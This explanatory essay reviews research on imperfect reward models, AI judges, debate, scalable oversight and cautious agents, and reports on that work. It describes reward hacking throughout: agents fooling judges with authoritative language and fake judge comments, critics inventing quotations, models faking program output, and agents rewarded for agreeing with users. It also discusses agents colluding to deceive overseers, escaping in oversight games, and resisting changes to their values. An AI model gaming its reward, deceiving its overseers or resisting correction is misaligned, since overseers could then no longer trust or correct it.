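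The difference becomes much larger when errors follow a pattern the agent can learn. Suppose honest work at some step succeeds 40% of the time and the judge recognises every success, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.4. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of misleading report, that report earns 1 every time. Training will make the report more common, even if the agent writes it only once in 1,000 attempts at first. Now suppose the judge always rejects good work written up as a table. The agent loses some rewards, then learns to write in paragraphs, and its work is as good as before.

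In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created both situations by putting errors into an otherwise perfect checker while training models to add and subtract decimals. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer was earning the reward by step 50, and the models stopped improving.

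The researchers also made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. A polite opening word did limited harm, because the model added it and still did the sums. But when the word was the name of a programming language, the model began writing programs and inventing their output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would follow.

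Wrong acceptances don't always become a bigger problem as training continues. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some faulty programs, and the problem did not grow over 400 training steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says its results don't establish that wrong acceptances are inherently worse. Gupta and Joshi reconcile much of the evidence by asking whether the agent can find and repeat the error.

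Wrong rejections also do particular harm in new situations. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A judge like that would make the battery agent less useful by discouraging it from proposing good but unfamiliar compounds, whereas wrong acceptances could teach it to mislead the chemists.

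Checks by people might correct a judge's mistakes, but they may have to be frequent. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth training step, models that would have stopped improving without it still did, but later. They needed the checker at every second step to prevent a collapse. The chemists could not check as much as half of the agent's work, and their checks on new compounds would not be perfect.

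Engineers can also train the judge to reject the tricks that agents have found. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the eight collapses that occurred without it. But a new search found other tricks, which the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Giving the judge a critic

Engineers can also give an AI judge the same kind of critic that helps human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

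The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before.

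Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had nearly always checked the answer. In one unsuccessful pairing, the share that checked fell from 82% to 31% when a critic took part, because the judge began to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. This might help explain why Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected human judges but not weaker AI judges.

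Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a laboratory could skip the later rounds to save computing power. However, Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings and did not train an agent on the improved labels. A critic that helps with ordinary answers might fail once an agent has been trained against it.

Kenton and colleagues did run that training. Their agent, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the agent's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the remaining share. The same model played agent and critic and learned from both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used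 the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the agent soon learned to exploit the judge, whose approval rose while the agent's accuracy fell. The agent used authoritative language, declared problems to be flawed, and wrote comments that seemed to come from the judge. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
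|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without the correct answers, engineers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop a run before it got worse.

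Debate did not remove the incentive to exploit the judge. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the agent's solution. A rebuttal from the agent made the weakened judge more accurate, although both sides used aggressive persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge by default unless engineers restrict them, and they note that another group's debate training made this exploitation worse.

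Two simpler remedies did worse than using the judge alone. The agent exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, and asking the agent to set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. The debate results are promising for mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular wrong line, but they don't show that debate would work for a ten-year forecast, where a plausible but wrong objection may look the same as a correct one.

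### When the agent is far more capable than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the system under supervision becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to escape detection or mislead the other. They rated both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use. If $E_O$ is the overseer's rating in a game and $E_A$ its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

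$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}$$

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. But a model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured using ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots. Some games favour the overseer. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were little better at misleading them.

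The researchers then considered a chain of increasingly capable overseers, as in recursive reward modelling, which works only if oversight succeeds at every step. Suppose that a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that ratings in the game rise one-for-one with general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points more capable in one jump then succeeds 50% of the time. Two jumps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, but four jumps of 100 points succeed together only 52% of the time.

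With the best number of links for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of overseeing a model 400 points more capable:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances fall further against stronger systems. The exact numbers matter less than the differences between games, because the games are simplified and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The overseer did best in Debate but still failed almost half the time, which is far too often for a reward that an agent will test in millions of training attempts. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the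 judge.

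## Can an agent be made cautious where its reward is unreliable?

A situation stops being new once people have scored it. Suppose the battery agent makes its new sulphur compound at step 340, and the chemists score the step after seeing the result. Engineers add that score to the reward model's training data, so the next compound of the same family is less new to the model. Steven Byrnes has argued that an agent that keeps learning while it works can't spend most of its time out of distribution, because whenever it does something outside the distribution, the feedback makes that behaviour part of it.

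The Atari experiments are consistent with this argument. The reward model trained a good agent while people kept correcting the model, but a bad one after the researchers froze it. However, the argument assumes continual learning, which is less common in language models than in other reinforcement learning. It also requires the new scores to be correct, which nobody can check for the ten-year forecasts.

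Byrnes allows two exceptions: irreversible actions, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. If the new compound fills the laboratory with hydrogen sulphide, the chemists can only give it a low score after the leak. Avoidance can leave an error in the reward model unnoticed. Suppose the model gives a dangerous furnace setting 7 points when it deserves −50, and gives the agent's usual setting 8. The agent has no reason to try the dangerous setting, so nobody corrects the 7. If the usual setting stops working months later, the agent switches to the dangerous one because it has the next-highest score.

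Relabelling corrects mistakes that an agent makes often and that do little harm, but it leaves irreversible mistakes and mistakes that nobody has seen, which matter most for safety. For these, engineers need either an agent that holds back before anyone has scored the situation or a way to get the score without letting the agent act.

### A charge for unusual behaviour

The KL penalty, which most developers already use with language models, makes an agent hold back by charging it for departing from its original behaviour. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original policy and $\pi$ the new one, the distance is

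$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

With a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of distance from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each action $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original policy chooses an action once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model overrates it by 10 points compared with everything else, the trained agent chooses it 0.7% of the time with $\tau=5$, 13% with $\tau=2$, and 96% with $\tau=1$.

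A strong penalty therefore limits the effect of the error. It would discourage an excellent action that deserved its extra 10 points just as much, because the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on whether its reward is correct.

The penalty is very useful because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes an action the original policy never takes. But the original policy is usually a model that imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weakens the protection. For example, suppose a chemist would never heat the sulphur compound in an open dish. An imitator trained without examples of such a compound can't be sure of this, so it gives the open dish a probability of 1%. A new policy that uses the open dish 1% of the time then incurs no penalty for doing so, although the penalty would be infinite if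 it were measured against the chemist's own behaviour.

The researchers proved a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the chemist's behaviour and favours short ones. Such an imitator can't rule out that the chemist will act quite differently after an unprecedented event, such as the first fire alarm. If adding the rule "after the first fire alarm, do whatever earns the most reward" makes the explanation 20 bits longer, the imitator has to give that version about a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the weight of the original. An agent can then follow the rule for the rest of its existence with a total penalty of at most 20 bits. More data about the chemist helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

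Cohen and colleagues showed part of this effect in an experiment with a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. It had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a safe, neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the imitator gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little of the remaining budget.

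Even when the agent had a budget of 10 nats, an AI judge preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time. With that budget, an agent can always do something the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. They conclude that engineers should watch the total distance over a conversation rather than the distance per token, since small distances at each step can add up to a complete change of behaviour. The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, because the model was far from the ideal imitator and the agent's silence was merely unhelpful.

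### Five reward models instead of one

A more selective form of caution holds the agent back only where the reward is doubtful. Engineers can train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random settings, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. A pessimistic reward is then the average score minus some multiple of the standard deviation. Here five reward models score two proposals for step 340:

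| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar oxide | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| New sulphur compound | 12, 3, 9, 1, 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

An agent that maximises the mean score makes the sulphur compound, while a pessimistic one makes the oxide. The pessimistic agent's deduction helps to offset selection's bias towards overrated outputs. It also has an advantage over the KL penalty, because an unusual proposal loses very little if all five models can score it reliably.

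The method fails when the models make the same mistake. Suppose a third proposal comes with the simulation that wrongly assumed a sealed tube. None of the five models detects the error, and they score the proposal 9, 9, 10, 9 and 8, although it deserves a 1. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is again 0.6, so the proposal scores 8.4 and wins. Subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation doesn't help, because the oxide has the same standard deviation and still loses by three points.

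Disagreement between the models reveals only the part of their errors that they don't share. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the scores will typically differ by about $4\sqrt{1-0.9}=1.3$ points, but the average of the five will typically be wrong by 3.8 points. High correlations are likely when the models learn from the same chemists' comparisons and start from the same language model.

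Such groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026).

### Looking for errors where training will lead

Engineers can also search for the reward's mistakes before training begins. They usually check an AI judge by having experts label a sample of the original model's outputs, but such a sample rarely contains the unusual outputs that the judge overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which picks outputs for labelling according to where training might lead.

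The method considers many possible corrections to the judge's scores. For each output, it takes the highest probability that a model trained on any of these corrected rewards would give it, then rescales these maxima so that they add up to 1. A small example has three outputs and three possible rewards:

| Possible reward | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 1% | 1% |
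| Second | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Third | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Highest value | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| **Share of labels** | **36%** | **32%** | **32%** |

Outputs B and C get almost as many labels as A, because each would become common if training turned out to use its reward.

In one test, a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An AI judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented blood pressures and other vital signs. The researchers used just eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the model using the revised judge.

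| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The other test used trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the unrevised judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after the same number of labels on envelope samples. Ordinary samples rarely contained a wrong answer, so collecting labels for every answer took more than 14,000 draws, whereas envelope sampling took about 450.

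These results are encouraging because they took so little expert effort, but they are limited. In the clinical test, another language model stood in for physicians. The method also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, an assumption engineers usually can't verify. Above all, the experts must label the strange output correctly when they see it. Envelope sampling could show the chemists a proposal with a faulty simulation, but they would still have to notice the fault.

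### A robot that earns nothing in strange surroundings

Robotics offers a blunter form of caution: withhold the dense reward whenever the scene looks unfamiliar. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on 30 demonstrations of each task. An AI model divided the demonstrations into stages, such as approaching an object, gripping it and moving it. If there are $K$ stages, numbered from zero, and the robot has completed a fraction $p$ of stage $k$, its reward is

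$$R=\frac{k+p}{K}$$

until it succeeds, when the reward becomes 1. A robot halfway through the third of four stages gets $(2+0.5)/4=0.625$. Two detectors compare what the camera shows with the demonstrations. One resets the stage to zero when the scene is too different, and the other removes the credit for progress. A separate check refuses to move past the gripping stage until the robot appears to hold the object securely.

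In simulation, robots trained on this reward pulled a cube to a target in 96% of tests and pushed one there in 94%, about as well as robots trained on a reward that engineers wrote by hand. Robots trained on this reward picked up a cube in 63% of tests, compared with 96% for those trained on the handwritten reward. A reward given only for success produced almost no successes on any of the three tasks. When the researchers removed the grip check, robots often continued towards the target with an empty gripper, because the reward rose before they held anything.

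The grip check clearly succeeds in verifying a dense reward against a physical fact. The evidence for the detectors is weaker, since the researchers did not test the system without them. They also did not train a physical robot, although they showed that the reward stayed low on videos of real failures, such as a dropped object. Such a detector stops the agent earning undeserved reward in strange situations, but it cannot tell a strange mistake from a strange success. In the battery laboratory, it would give the new sulphur compound zero reward, however good the compound was.

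### Scoring accidents that never happened

People can sometimes score a dangerous action without anyone taking it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. A neural network first learns to predict what follows from each action, so it can serve as a simulator. The system then generates sequences of behaviour in the simulator, a person scores them, and a reward model learns from the scores. The agent starts work in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the reward model.

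The system looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which a group of reward models disagree
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which adds dangerous situations to the training data
- behaviour unlike anything the person has scored

This search addresses Byrnes's second exception, the situations an agent avoids. In one test, agents had to reach a goal on a flat map that also contained a trap. They trained in the corner near the goal, so those that learned only from their own experience rarely went near the trap, and their reward models never learned about it. When the researchers moved the starting point to the trap's corner, these agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST had generated hypothetical examples of the trap and requested feedback on them. Its reward model recognised every unsafe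 position, and its agent never entered one.

The users in these tests were programs that always gave the right score. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with human users in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent moved around a three-dimensional arena, seeing only a camera view, and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, and scoring the imagined clips took another ten hours. For each 50-step clip, a contractor spent about 90 seconds drawing a curve of how the reward should rise and fall, which produced a dense reward.

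| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | How it learned about the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 falls, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 on average | Imagined falls |
| Random movement | 1 on average | Did not learn |

Over the whole process, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary training. All its falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers replaced the curves with occasional labels of "good" and "unsafe", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because few of the imagined clips showed an apple being eaten.

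In another arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward the agent received. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from imagined clips that touching the blocks was bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

ReQueST therefore meets both requirements for a safe reward in these arenas: people can supply the reward without an accident, and it teaches the right aim. Applying ReQueST to the battery project would be much harder. Leike and Reddy (2019) acknowledge in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that a good simulator can be hard to obtain for a complicated environment. If the simulator didn't include the new compound's release of hydrogen sulphide, it would show the chemists a harmless white powder, and they would give it a high score.

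The imagined behaviour also has to be strange enough to be informative but realistic enough for people to judge. In a racing game, ReQueST worked best when the simulator kept the clips realistic, but finding the trap on the map required positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting corner. Finally, people must recognise danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but may not hold for future systems, which could tamper with their reward in ways that people can't recognise.

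### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe could ask a person what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this and is also pessimistic. The agent assigns a degree of belief to each possible model of the world on a list. It selects the models it believes most, adding them until their combined share of its total belief exceeds a fraction $\beta$, and judges every plan by its worst result under any of those models.

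Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% to four models. The first three predict rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for making an oxide, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for making the sulphur compound. The third predicts 0 because, in that model, the compound poisons everyone. With $\beta=0.85$, the agent considers only the first two models and makes the sulphur compound. With $\beta=0.95$, it also considers the third and makes the oxide. If even the best plan has a worst case of zero, or if a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose.

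Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For every model of the world, the agent also considers a twin in which all reward stops once that event occurs. The twin makes the same predictions until then, so no evidence can count against it. If $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model and $c$ is how believable the twin is in comparison, the probability of a first occurrence that the mentor didn't choose is at most

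$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

If $w=0.01$ and $c=0.001$, keeping this probability below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. The mentor only has to avoid causing the event. The mentor doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous, and the designers don't have to describe it. The guarantee also requires the true model of the world to be on the agent's list, and nobody could run the full calculation for a realistic environment.

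Cohen and colleagues suggest using the same idea to repair the KL penalty. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the chemist assigns to it. If three models give the sealed tube 90%, 70% and 100%, and the open dish 10%, 30% and 0%, the lowest values are 70% and 0%. The agent asks for help with the remaining 30% probability, and the penalty for using the open dish becomes infinite. The researchers proved that, if the true model of the chemist is among the plausible ones, this penalty is at least as strict as one based on the chemist's real behaviour. They could not test the imitator because no one knows how to compute it efficiently. A group of ordinary imitation models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant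 possibility.

Another line of work replaces the list of world models with a measure of similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through a series of steps without a catastrophe. The chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, so small risks add up over a long project. The paper first proves that in the worst case, any agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

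They then showed that the agent can escape this dilemma if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and if advice carries over to similar situations. Under the second condition, using the mentor's advice for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds at most $L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ to the risk, where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between them. If $L=0.1$ and the nearest known case is 0.05 away, the added risk is at most half a percentage point. The agent follows what it has learned when it is near known cases and asks the mentor when it is far from them. As the number of steps grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks.

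*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. The paper illustrates why an agent needs a mentor with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. However intelligent the agent is, it can't tell which is which without help or prior knowledge.

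How quickly the algorithm's average loss per step shrinks depends on $n$, the number of features needed to describe a situation. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, the loss shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving the loss takes 16 times as many steps with one feature, but about four million times as many with ten. The algorithm also needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly. The researchers compare this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has built.

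All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. In Plaut's work the mentor may make mistakes, and the agent will then do about as well as someone who makes those mistakes. Asking for help works well when the agent is new to a situation and the chemist is not, as when the agent encounters a furnace that the chemist has used before. At step 340 the chemist has never handled the compound either, so if the agent asks for help, the chemist has to guess instead. The chemist's guess may still be better, since a chemist who knows that sulphides can give off poisonous gas may choose to work in a sealed glovebox.

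### What caution costs

The proof that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented disasters applies equally to discoveries. The first synthesis of a better battery material is also an event that has never happened, so the agent would leave it to the mentor. Like an agent trained with MONA, it might never propose anything that people don't already understand.

A cautious agent can still surpass its mentor at familiar work. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to prefer the better action whatever the value of $\beta$. In the laboratory, an agent might become faster and more consistent than any chemist at testing known compounds. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level without catastrophe, but they say it gives no way to reach the best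 possible performance.

A cautious agent can still pursue new ideas if it can investigate them safely. In the example of the five reward models, the sulphur compound scored 2.8 after the deduction and the oxide 5.4. Suppose making a few milligrams of the compound in a sealed glovebox would settle the disagreement between the models, with an even chance that the compound's score would rise to 7.4. If it didn't, the agent could still make the oxide, so the average score after testing would be 6.4. The test is therefore worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than one point. The agent has to plan for what it might learn, because a rule that only compares the present scores would always choose the oxide. Testing works for dangers that show up in a small, quick sample, but much less well for a material that may fail after ten years.

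Engineers could also restrict caution to the steps that might do irreversible harm and let ordinary relabelling correct the rest. If the battery project has 20 such steps, chemists who spend ten minutes on each need a little over three hours, compared with 83 hours for all 500. This saves time only if they know which 20 steps to check. Opening a dish in damp air is an ordinary step with an oxide but a dangerous one with some sulphides. If nobody has made the compound before, the agent and the chemists may not find out whether the step is dangerous until they open the dish.

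## Can values learned in familiar situations carry over without new feedback?

A chemist who has never handled the new sulphur compound may not know whether it gives off gas, but already knows that poisoning a colleague would be bad. The chemist doesn't need anyone to score a gas leak before deciding to avoid one. If training could give an agent the same values, and those values still guided it at step 340, the laboratory could do without many of the rewards it can't supply reliably.

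For this to work, the agent's values have to carry over to new situations at least as well as its abilities do. An agent that keeps its skill but loses its values when it meets an unfamiliar compound is dangerous because it can competently pursue the wrong aim, whereas one that loses both is only useless.

### Why values might be the easier part

Beren Millidge argued in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values should carry over further than abilities. People often write about their values, so a language model learns a lot about them from ordinary text before it receives any reward. Millidge points out that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a large language model. If so little extra training is enough, the large model must already represent most of what is needed to judge responses.

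Like Leike and colleagues, Millidge thinks judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. Even in unfamiliar situations, young children know what they want long before they can get it. An agent unsure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but an agent unsure how to achieve something has to experiment.

These arguments are most convincing when someone has already described the outcome. Any current language model can classify a leak that poisons two people as bad. But a correct reward for step 340 also depends on whether heating a particular powder in an open dish will cause such a leak, which is a question about chemistry. The ten-year forecasts are also hard because the outcome has to be predicted before it can be judged.

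Millidge accepts that a policy trained without restraint may still exploit errors in its reward model. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to turn a model's knowledge of values into an agent's motives.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

A model that accurately predicts what the chemists will approve of could use its predictions to help them or to deceive them. This is one reason others disagree with Millidge and expect capabilities to carry over better than alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares described this tendency as one of the field's central technical difficulties.

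*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, proposes a reason why flawed values may go uncorrected. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answer to a problem with logarithms nearly always begins with 2. If the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, the simulated bridge fails, and the model can trace the failure back to its mistake. Now suppose that training meant to teach kindness has also taught the model to make people dependent on it. This desire causes no similar failure that would expose it as a mistake. The model may notice the desire, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training.

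The essay draws a parallel with humans, who fix abilities that fail them but keep desires that no longer serve the function they evolved for. A burst of adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but not pass a mathematics test, so people learn to calm themselves before tests. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but people who use contraception feel no need to correct the mismatch.

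A model might instead want to have whatever values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct itself. The essay accepts this possibility but notes that someone must first instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires.

In a review of this debate, Steven Byrnes emphasizes how new abilities change an agent's situation. People invent ideas, keep the ones that seem right and build on them, without outside training data. Byrnes uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems can do this in every field. He imagines a designer who gave early humans a taste for sugar so that they would eat well, and who returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream. The taste hasn't changed, but people have created options that the designer never considered. An agent that invents new kinds of chemistry could likewise create choices that its training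 never prepared it for.

One reader replied to Byrnes that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions, and that people get much of their morality from culture and reflection, since almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are "basically fine", but credited this mainly to their imitation of human writing. He expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on later systems, so the good behaviour of today's models is weaker evidence of how later ones will behave.

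### An agent that ran past the coin

Experiments with games show that an agent can remain skilled in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, even when every reward in training was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

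The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards in training, and the agents had learned the one that was apparently easier.

Other games produced the same kind of failure. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up was always sensible. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

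More varied training helped a great deal. The agents chose the coin far more often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. However, the researchers knew which two features to separate. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

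These agents were small networks trained only on the game, not on any text about coins, so the experiments don't refute Millidge's claim about language models. They do show that correct rewards can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. In the battery project, an agent would earn the same rewards whether it learned to avoid poisonous gas or to avoid setting off the gas alarm, as long as the alarm detected every gas the agent made.

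### Byrnes's dilemma

Further rewards could correct this, since an agent that kept earning nothing at the end of the level would eventually learn to look for the coin. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that further rewards cause a different failure when the reward is imperfect. He is writing about a type of AI, not yet built, that would learn much as he thinks the brain does. One part would keep learning how the world works, while another would use temporal-difference learning to adjust the agent's desires (which plans its value function rates highly) to match the rewards it receives.

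Suppose a leak that someone notices costs the agent 10 points, while one that nobody notices earns it 1 point for the time it saved by not sealing a tube. Early in training people notice every leak, so the agent values leaks at −10. Later, a few accidental leaks go unnoticed. With a learning rate of 0.1, each one moves the agent's estimate for unnoticed leaks a tenth of the way towards 1. After $n$ of them the estimate is

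$$V_n=1-11\times 0.9^{\,n}$$

The first raises it from −10 to −8.9, and the 23rd makes it positive. The agent began with the value the chemists wanted, but continued training replaced it with a preference for unnoticed leaks.

The engineers could stop adjusting the agent's desires while the estimate is still −10. But the agent would then have to apply its old idea of a "leak" to new cases. A new compound might release a harmless gas that turns poisonous weeks later in the ventilation system, or it might stay sealed in the battery and escape only when someone recycles the battery. Each case resembles a leak in some ways and not in others. Byrnes calls this problem *concept extrapolation*. He uses "goal misgeneralisation" for failures that happen when engineers don't update an agent's desires, and "reward hacking" for failures that happen when they do and the updates make things worse.

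People face such cases too, but they can think about them from several angles and notice how they feel about each. Byrnes thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. When people ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to apply to any situation. An agent has only the associations it has learned. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every new option and do nothing, or be indifferent.

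Byrnes argues that a language model's sensible replies to questions about strange futures don't show that its values would carry over to unfamiliar situations. Science fiction and people's reactions to it are all over the internet, so these futures are not really out of distribution. He compares a situation that is out of distribution to the modern world as an ancient Egyptian would see it.

Choosing when to stop is hard. In ordinary machine learning, early stopping works because a network tends to learn the simple, true pattern before the errors in the data. Byrnes doubts that good values are simpler than bad ones. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe. He expects an agent to learn the second one first, because people's annoyance is what it can observe, and in that case no stopping point would be a good one.

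The agent might also interfere with changes to its values. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it. An agent with good values could similarly avoid experiences that would corrupt them, but an agent with bad values could avoid correction the same way.

People disagree about how bad the failures from stopping early would be. Some expect catastrophe, while others expect a gradual drift or a future that is merely worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards blatant failures but admits that he doesn't have much of a crisp argument for this.

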